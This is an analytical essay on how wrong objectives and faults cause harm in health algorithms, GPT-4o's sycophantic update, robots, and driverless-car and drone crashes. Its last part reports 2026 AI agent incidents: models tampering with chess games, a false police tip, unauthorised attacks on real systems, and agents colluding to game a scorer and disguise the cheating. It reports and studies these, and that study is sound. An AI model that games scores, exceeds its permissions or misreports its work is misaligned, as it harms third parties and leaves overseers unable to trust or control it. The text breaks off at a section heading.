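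The score predicted cost well. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An engineer testing the algorithm on the task its makers had set would have passed it.

The records of illness, however, showed that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust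 of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the causes, people who received less care cost less, so the algorithm scored them as needing less.

To estimate the effect, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. Black patients' share of automatic qualifiers rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

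Doctors had the final say on many patients, but this hardly corrected the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the sickest patients at each score.

Cost was a bad measure of need, but an understandable choice because sicker people cost more on average, the data are easy to get, and the programme was partly meant to save money. To the extent that a hospital wanted to find its most expensive patients, it had no objective mismatch. But Obermeyer and colleagues take the algorithm's stated purpose to be predicting complex health needs, and the measure failed for that purpose.

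They also tested a fix by training one model to predict total cost and another to predict active chronic conditions, using the same method and the same kinds of input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 26.7% in the illness model. As expected, the illness model was somewhat less accurate on cost. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's.

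The manufacturer then confirmed the finding on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the White patients. The team and the manufacturer tried changing only the algorithm's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose Optum division sold the software as Impact Pro. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product. Obermeyer and colleagues say that putting the new target into use is a goal for a later version.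 Their 84% is good evidence that the repair works on patients' records, but it does not show that any patient got better care because of it.

### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had recognized the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

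OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks happened. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

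Some invented numbers show how this can happen without any signal breaking. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. Once the weight passes one third, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though both signals score the answers as they did before.

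Thumbs-up data are also a weak measure of what is good for people, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". So the measure was flawed, as well as the weight given to it. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish measurements of how much more sycophantic the model had become or how much each change contributed.

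The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which is much the same measure it had used in training, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the measure was misleading. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and trial results were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

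Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when trial results look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. Restoring the old version removed the faulty update, but the other measures were still promises when OpenAI published them. Their value depends on whether the company follows them the next time good trial results conflict with testers' impressions.

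### "Clean the kitchen"

A driving system has one job and a health-care algorithm makes one kind of prediction, so their designers can at least try to list what matters. That list is much harder to write for a general-purpose robot, which takes an instruction in ordinary language and has to infer what the instruction leaves out.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to "clean the kitchen". Bleach and ammonia are both powerful cleaners, but mixing them is dangerous. People who ask for a clean kitchen don't tell the robot to avoid this because they take it for granted. A robot that maximised cleanliness alone might mix them.

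Robot engineers have good methods for preventing collisions. They describe the robot and its surroundings with physical quantities such as positions, speeds and forces, mark some combinations as unsafe, and design the controller to avoid them. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with what they call semantic safety, where the danger depends on what things are and who is present. Their examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, leaving a blanket on a space heater and giving a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. The robot's arm can move in exactly the same way whether it hands the blueberry to a baby or an adult.

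They consider it infeasible to list all such limits. A kitchen with 200 objects has 19,900 pairs of objects, and even a rule for each pair would not cover the blueberry, which is dangerous only to certain people. Other limits depend on timing. Sinha and colleagues point out that switching off a building's electricity is safe only during planned maintenance. The harm can also come long after the action, as it would with the blanket.

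The limits are all part of U, but the instruction mentions almost none of them. Designers of a single-purpose machine can discover an omission once and add it to the score, whereas a general-purpose robot faces new omissions with each new task and household. One proposal, which Knox and colleagues trace to Amodei and colleagues, is to penalise the machine for its overall impact on its surroundings, so that nobody has to list every possible side effect. Knox and colleagues warn that this has some of the same drawbacks as hints about how to drive. In the kitchen example, the robot could be penalised for the cleaning itself, since cleaning a kitchen means changing it.

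A robot may also have information about the limits of a task and still exceed them. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips, then grips so hard that it crushes them, though it has carried out the literal instruction. This is an objective mismatch if the robot's training rewarded a secure grip and ignored the state of the chips, but a malfunction if a faulty force sensor read too low.

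The paper's argument is about hypothetical robots, and it includes no measurements of how often real ones mix chemicals or crush food. Current models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including warnings about bleach, so a robot built on one may well have learned not to mix it with other chemicals. The famous examples are therefore less worrying than those nobody thought to write down.

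### Isn't this just a design error?

A sceptic could call all of these cases ordinary design errors under a grander name, in which somebody chose a bad formula and somebody else should have checked it. The people closest to the cases often describe them this way. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". According to KFF Health News, Obermeyer told the Los Angeles Times that "we shouldn't be blaming the algorithm". Knox and colleagues similarly dislike the term "reward hacking" because it blames the software for correctly maximising a flawed score.

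As the sceptic says, these were design errors, and the people who made them are responsible. Avizienis and colleagues' term "specification fault" already describes such errors. But these differ from most design errors in two ways that affect how engineers should look for them.

A system with the wrong objective can pass every test of its components. A test with a tape measure will expose a programmer's confusion of feet with metres, but the health-care algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups of patients, and OpenAI's update did well in the evaluations and with users. Both would have passed more tests of the same kind. People found the problems by comparing each system with something other than its proxy, such as patients' blood pressure or the judgement of testers who knew how the model was supposed to behave. Knox and colleagues' question about the parked car works in the same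 way and can be answered by hand.

The other difference is that stronger optimisation can make the result worse. Suppose that each metre per second of speed lets cart (c) make 12 more deliveries an hour, and that the warehouse's managers would give up 3v² deliveries an hour to avoid the near misses and injuries at speed v. Then

R(v) = 12v and U(v) = 12v − 3v²

A crude planner that considers only speeds up to 2 metres per second picks 2. R, the score the engineers watch, is then 24, and U is 12, the highest possible at any speed. A better planner searches the motor's whole range and picks 3, which raises R to 36 but lowers U to 9. If the managers then buy a motor that can reach 4 metres per second, R rises to 48 and U drops to 0, so the cart is worth no more to them than one that never leaves its charger.

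Not every trade-off has this effect. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose score counts fuel as well as collisions. If both have the right weights, saving fuel while doing slightly worse elsewhere raises the total value, because people care about fuel use. Harm comes when the system does better on something people don't value for its own sake, such as staying in the centre of the lane, but worse on something they do. Some learning systems have even driven in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly, and AI agents that cheat on their tasks exploit their scores similarly.

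The evidence for this second difference is thinner than for the first. Neither deployed case includes a measurement of how U changed as the optimisation grew stronger. The health-care experiments come closest, since the model that best predicted cost selected the fewest Black patients, but those models differed in their targets, not in how strongly they were optimised. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers who tune reward functions by trial and error do so during short training runs, then train the final system for longer without having seen what the reward function leads to under stronger optimisation.

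The same problem arises when people do the optimising. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, came out of writing about monetary policy and university audits. A warehouse manager with a bonus for deliveries might also speed up the carts. But the manager would probably hear about the near misses and could decide that the bonus was not worth it, whereas cart (c)'s planner has no term in its score for near misses.

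## How do faults and objectives combine in one accident?

Each of the warehouse carts had one thing wrong with it, but investigators of real accidents usually find several causes. Often a decision that was sensible in normal conditions made a small mistake much more harmful. The numbered chains below describe four such events, with each link labelled as hardware (a physical part, working or not), software (how the system perceived, predicted or calculated), objective (what the designers set the system to prefer) or human (what people did or decided). Some links have two labels, and others could, because people choose every objective and write the software.

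### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

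1. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who had to watch the road and also log events on a tablet. (human)
2. Uber's system switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. (hardware and human)
3. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the classification from the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". (software)
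4. At each change, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It assumed that "other" objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles would keep to their lane, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. (software)
5. The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that she was in its path. It then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. (objective)
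6. After that second, the braking that the software allowed itself could no longer prevent a collision. In such cases the design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, with no hard braking to make the impact less severe. (objective)
7. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. (human)

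The car logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its designers had not considered that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman who was crossing as one.

The one-second delay looks like the obvious culprit, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it alone would have changed little. From the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22.3 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency, and it was travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of

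v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared

Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 meters per second squared, but Uber's software capped braking at 7. It also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds. If the car had begun braking at once under both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. The late recognition did more harm than the delay because it left so little time for anything else to work.

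Volvo's own braking system might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course, where a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

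Uber's rule about braking made more sense if an alert operator was ready to step in. But the car did not warn the operator when the delay began, and Uber rarely reviewed the footage from its inward-facing cameras. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes. It also points out that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as the automation fails less often. Uber's design therefore depended on human monitoring that was likely to get worse as the driving software improved.

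After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking even when it could only soften an impact, and kept each object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Cruise's pull-over

Five years later, on the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse the crash and filed a partly redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's data with the timeline from a law firm's investigation.

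1. A woman crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane beside the robotaxi's. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and its driver fled. (human)
2. The robotaxi had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but its software did not consider that they might collide with each other. It sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before it hit her, at 18.6 miles per hour. A front wheel ran over her. (software)
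3. The car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. The software had the wrong position for her and concluded that the collision had come from the side. (hardware and software)
4. Cruise had designed the car to choose its response according to the type of collision. The supposed side impact led it to pull over out of traffic, when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. (objective)
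5. The car came to a halt and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. It had also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. (software)
6. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. (human)
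7. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her legs held back one wheel's motion relative to the others, and the software took the difference in speeds for a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car. (software)

Luu writes, in notes on the law firm's report, that the design allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet while pulling over. The last error in the accident helped her, because a false diagnosis of a hardware fault made the car stop sooner. The car's left-side camera had her legs in view the whole time.

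Koopman reports that Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise crash, and treats the crash as an example of ISO 21448's "functional insufficiencies". After the impact, the problem was that Cruise's software had the wrong location for the pedestrian. Its changing classification of her did not matter, unlike in Tempe, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

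Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the purpose of the post-collision manoeuvre as minimising "safety risks and other disruption". The two aims usually coincide, since a car stopped in traffic is both dangerous and a nuisance, but here they conflicted. Koopman suspects that the design was partly a response to public criticism of earlier Cruise cars that had stopped and blocked streets. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman points out, the term refers only to a stable stop that reduces crash risk, so reaching one doesn't mean that the risk is as low as it could be.

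Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman is more contentious. Exponent thinks that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. But it calculated that the car would have missed her if it had requested braking as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman adds that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane a few seconds earlier, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The second movement is much less contentious. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

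### Two drones that switched off in the air

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell to the ground during testing near Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. Nobody was hurt. There is less public evidence about this accident than about the two cars, and much of it comes from a Bloomberg investigation that other outlets republished or summarised.

1. Amazon left out a part that its older MK27 drone had, a pair of metal prongs called squat switches that confirm a landing when the ground presses them in. (hardware and human)
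2. A software update made the lidar more likely to give false readings. (software)
3. The first drone dropped its package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres), false readings led its software to conclude that it had landed. (software)
4. The software cut power to all six propellers, as it should have done on the ground. (objective)
5. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet. (software)

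The heights and times come from The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the NTSB's record, lists the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.

The role of the weather is disputed. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* cites NTSB documents, reviewed by Bloomberg, that say the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. Bloomberg also reported light rain that morning. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both accounts attribute the crashes to a false altitude reading and a software update. If it was dry, however, the drones misjudged their altitude even in good weather,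 and grounding them when it rained would not have been enough to prevent the crashes.

The role of the missing switches is the most disputed part of the explanation. Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Droning On*, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Much depends on how the software would have used the switches. If it had required both a lidar reading of zero height and a pressed switch to conclude that the drone had landed, a drone at 66 metres would have kept flying, because nothing was pressing the switch. If either signal had been enough, a faulty switch could also have made a drone fall. A bad lidar update would probably not have affected the switches, because they are a different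 kind of sensor. A second lidar with the same software would have helped much less.

The Mars Polar Lander also shut off its engines in the air after a false touchdown signal. In both cases the action was right for the situation the software had stored, and there was no time to correct it. An object dropped from 66 metres hits the ground in about four seconds.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

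On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives Waymo's account, and press reports add some details.

1. The power failed in nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. (hardware, outside the cars)
2. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. Waymo had set up these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. (objective)
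3. Many cars met dark lights at about the same time, and their requests arrived faster than the remote staff could answer them. (human)
4. The cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. (objective)
5. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. (human)

At its worst, the power cut affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and this may have contributed. The article describes the loss of contact with remote staff as the main danger, while Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Hiring more staff would shorten a backlog, but it would not help a car that cannot reach them.

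A backlog can appear quite suddenly, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 questions a minute. If the cars ask 15 a minute, each gets an answer almost at once. If they ask 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that asks then will wait 15 minutes. In general, if questions arrive at a rate λ and staff answer them at a rate μ, the wait after t minutes is

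(λ − μ) × t / μ

as long as λ is the larger. Twice as many questions turned a negligible wait into a quarter of an hour. This fits Waymo's statement that the checks had worked well in smaller power cuts. In practice the queue would level off, because a waiting car asks no further questions, but that is little comfort to anyone stuck behind it.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the basic rule often worked. Waymo has not said how many requests the cars made or how long they waited. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis blocked one another, so staff might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

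When a single car pauses briefly at a confusing intersection, it lowers the risk of a mistake and causes little disruption. Waymo's designers chose this rule when the fleet was small, and each pause became more disruptive once hundreds of cars might be pausing at the same time. Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively at intersections where the traffic lights are out.

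### When the fallback does the harm

Designers give automated systems fallback manoeuvres to use when the system judges that it cannot continue normally. A fallback is itself an objective, because choosing to stop, pull over or hand control to a person means ranking one outcome above another. Designers choose a fallback for the conditions they expect. If a fault or a misjudgement triggers it in other conditions, it can do more harm than having no fallback.

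The drones' power cut-off is an ordinary step in landing, so it isn't strictly a fallback, but it went wrong in the same way.

| System | Action | Conditions it suits | Conditions on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Delay braking, then leave the emergency to the operator | False alarms are common and the operator is alert | The alarm was real and the operator was distracted |
| Cruise's robotaxi | Pull over after a side collision | Nobody is under the car | A woman was under the car |
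| Amazon's MK30 | Cut power to the propellers | The drone is on the ground | The drones were 66 and 56 metres up |
| Waymo's taxis | Wait for a remote worker to confirm | Few cars ask at once | Many cars asked at once |

A small calculation shows how sure a car should be before it pulls over. Suppose that staying put after a collision does an average harm of a, because other traffic may hit the stopped car. Pulling over does no harm if the road underneath is clear, but does harm b if somebody is there. If q is the probability that somebody is there, pulling over is the better choice only if

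q × b < a, or q < a / b

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as the average harm from a stationary car, the car should pull over only when the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Cruise's car had braked because an object in its path might be a person, and then hit that object. The available evidence could hardly have put the chance that low, and the car's designers did not make it check before pulling over.

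Designers can also underestimate how often a fault and the wrong conditions will occur together. Suppose the software mistakes 1 collision in 1,000 for a side impact, and 1 collision in 1,000 leaves somebody under the car. If the two are independent, they coincide in one collision in a million. But someone lying close to the car is hard for the lidar to see. If the software misreads half of those collisions, the two coincide in one collision in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. (These numbers are invented too.)

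The other cases were similar. In the blackout, the same power failure created the questions and, if Axios is right about the phone networks, made them harder to answer. Both drones fell because of the same update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. In Tempe, the operator was the software's backup, but reliable software was itself a reason for her attention to drift.

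No single fallback is safe in every situation. Cruise changed its software so that the car would have stayed in place after the collision, but Waymo's cars caused trouble in the blackout by doing the same. Always stopping would have spared the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, but it could also leave an ambulance stuck behind a row of stationary taxis. The right fallback depends on the situation, so the car must choose it using the same perception that may just have failed.

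### Inevitable accidents or missing constraints?

Researchers disagree about how to explain such accidents. According to Perrow's normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful people are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they also add interactions between parts.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, treats safety as a matter of control. An accident happens when nothing enforces a necessary constraint on the system's behaviour, such as "never cut the engines in the air". The constraint may be missing from the software, or a controller may break it because its picture of the situation is wrong. Operators, managers and regulators count as controllers too, since each is supposed to keep something within limits. On this view, an accident in which every component worked is nothing strange,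 and it is usually preventable. (Leveson's method of hazard analysis looks for the missing constraints in advance.)

The Tempe crash fits Leveson's account much better than Perrow's. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained them for this using motorised dummies. People in the company therefore knew about the hazard, but the company did not turn this knowledge into a constraint on the software. The NTSB also found gaps in oversight. Uber supervised its operators poorly, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests. Perrow's theory does explain one part of the accident. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking because two safety systems interfered with each other, which is the kind of interaction Perrow warned about.

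The first impact in the Cruise accident has some of the marks of a normal accident. It required a pedestrian to stop in the road, a Nissan driver to fail to brake, and the pedestrian to be thrown in an unlucky direction, all within a few seconds. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called anticipating this an "insane hypothetical". But preventing the dragging didn't require anyone to foresee the Nissan collision. Koopman proposes that before a car moves after a collision, it should establish where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. That rule would also cover a cyclist who falls or a child who trips.

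Leveson's account also covers what Cruise did after the accident. A regulator can control a company only if the regulator knows what happened. In its first meetings with federal and state regulators, Cruise played or tried to play a video that included the dragging. Its staff did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

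The drone crashes are the simplest case for Leveson's theory. The sequence was short, the missing constraint is easy to state, and the Mars Polar Lander had shown 25 years earlier what can happen without it. The coupling was tight, with about four seconds between the mistake and the impact, but there was little complexity for Perrow's theory to explain.

Perrow's theory fits the blackout best. The power grid, the traffic, the remote staff and the cars all affected one another, and the shared queue coupled otherwise unrelated cars. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would have gone well. Still, the accident was not inevitable. Waymo had been through smaller power cuts, and it could have limited how many cars were waiting for answers at once, or sent cars to park once the queue passed some length. It did suspend the service that day, but only after the backlog had formed. An engineer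 who considered one car at a time would be unlikely to write such fleet-wide constraints.

Leveson's explanation fits all four cases too easily, because after any accident somebody can name a constraint that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether the company had enough information to write that constraint beforehand. Uber clearly did, and Amazon probably did. Waymo knew about power cuts but may not have known at what point its queue would overflow. Cruise is the hardest to judge. It could have required a check under the car without foreseeing this crash, but few people had had a reason to consider what a driverless car should do in the second after it runs somebody over.

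Perrow's claim is also hard to test, since "inevitable" sets no time limit. In its recall report, however, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash, so at that rate the chance of at least one such collision was about 5% to 40%. A fleet that drove 100 million miles, as Waymo's had by the time of the blackout, could expect between one and ten. Cruise could have tested carefully for years without encountering the problem, while a larger fleet with the same design would almost certainly have encountered it. Cruise's update removed this particular combination, but the estimate does not cover others that nobody has yet seen.

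## Do AI agents fail through wrong objectives or through erratic errors?

Unlike a driverless car in traffic, an AI agent that meets an obstacle can usually stop and tell its user what went wrong. In several incidents in 2026, agents carried on and did things nobody wanted. If a wrong objective caused this, the same agent should do much the same thing whenever it meets the same obstacle, whereas after an erratic error, another attempt at the same task would probably turn out differently.

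### How an obstacle becomes an unintended action

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent for a stock report by evening. The agent calls a tool to count the boxes in aisle 7 and gets an error. It can stop and report that the count is missing, or it can use last week's figure, which makes the report look complete.

Which it does depends partly on how its training scored similar situations. Suppose a report that passed a check earned 1 point, anything else earned nothing, and the check caught nine copied figures out of ten. Copying then earned 0.1 points on average and stopping earned 0, so training favoured copying even though it usually failed. In general, if a workaround succeeds with probability p and an honest account of the obstacle earns h points, the workaround scores better whenever

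p > h

With h at 0, even a workaround that is very unlikely to succeed has a higher expected score than stopping. With h at 0.3, the agent would do better to admit that the count was missing. The score is a proxy for a useful report, but it leaves out honesty. Denying the agent permission can have the same effect as a broken tool, because a score that counts only finished tasks gives no credit for respecting the refusal.

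The effect is easiest to see when an agent has no honest way to succeed. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess program that was far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of its 123 runs. Both models are now old, but the experiment isolates the cause well. "Nothing malfunctioned," Ward writes, because the models pursued the objective they had been given.

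### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the account Anthropic published on 9 October. The company had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about a killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no such description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

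Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The model was supposed to find something to do on the page, and submitting the form met that instruction. As with the robot told to "clean the kitchen", the instructions omitted a limit that the people writing them took for granted, in this case that the model should not pretend to be a witness.

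This looks like an objective mismatch, but the published case is a single run. The model might have invented a witness every time, or only once, if Anthropic had shown it the same page 100 times. An invented witness in every run would suggest a lasting cause in the model or its instructions, while one in a single run would suggest a chance error.

The same account describes Claude models working around restrictions to get data that websites charged for. Those cases are closer to the stock report, because the models continued despite an obstacle. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

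### When the agent has the wrong information

Anthropic's earlier incidents began with human error. Between April and July 2026, its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

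OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated explanation, attributes these events to a malfunction caused by the misconfigured tests. In a September assessment, Anthropic instead called its models' actions misaligned. The two descriptions are compatible. The misconfiguration gave the models false information about their situation, much as the false touchdown signal did for the Mars Polar Lander, and an attack on a simulated company would have harmed nobody.

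Anthropic tested whether false information fully explained the attacks by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This is better evidence of a problem with the objective than the original incident, because false information explains less of the model's behavior. The evidence is still partial, since a model may not fully accept a correction that contradicts its earlier instructions.

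Anthropic considers the problem narrow because its models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. The company also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its researchers have separately published case studies of a different problem, in which a model acts on its own motive against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

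A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to saying that models "go rogue" or "escape", because this language suits companies that would rather people think of faulty products as independent actors. The objection is fair, and words such as "believe" also need care. When investigators write that an agent believed something, they usually mean that the agent stated it in its written reasoning or that its actions made sense only on that assumption.

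### Twelve hundred agents and a broken test

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw an agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

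METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looks into why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents shared the aim of getting the automated scorer to pass tasks they could not solve. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

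The agents' false belief that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them made things worse. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof of success that the test required, and most of what they did afterward was an effort to make that proof look honestly earned. With accurate information, they could have cheated immediately and might never have attacked anyone. They would still have cheated, though, so better information would have changed their method but not their aim.

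The agents' behaviour is hard to describe as erratic. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, divided the work among themselves, and sometimes risked their own scores by running experiments to help the group. But METR studied agents that had joined in, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. The investigators also had far too many records to read, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The report is therefore good evidence of what the participants were trying to do, but it provides little basis for estimating how likely another agent with the same task would have been to join them.

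### A deleted database

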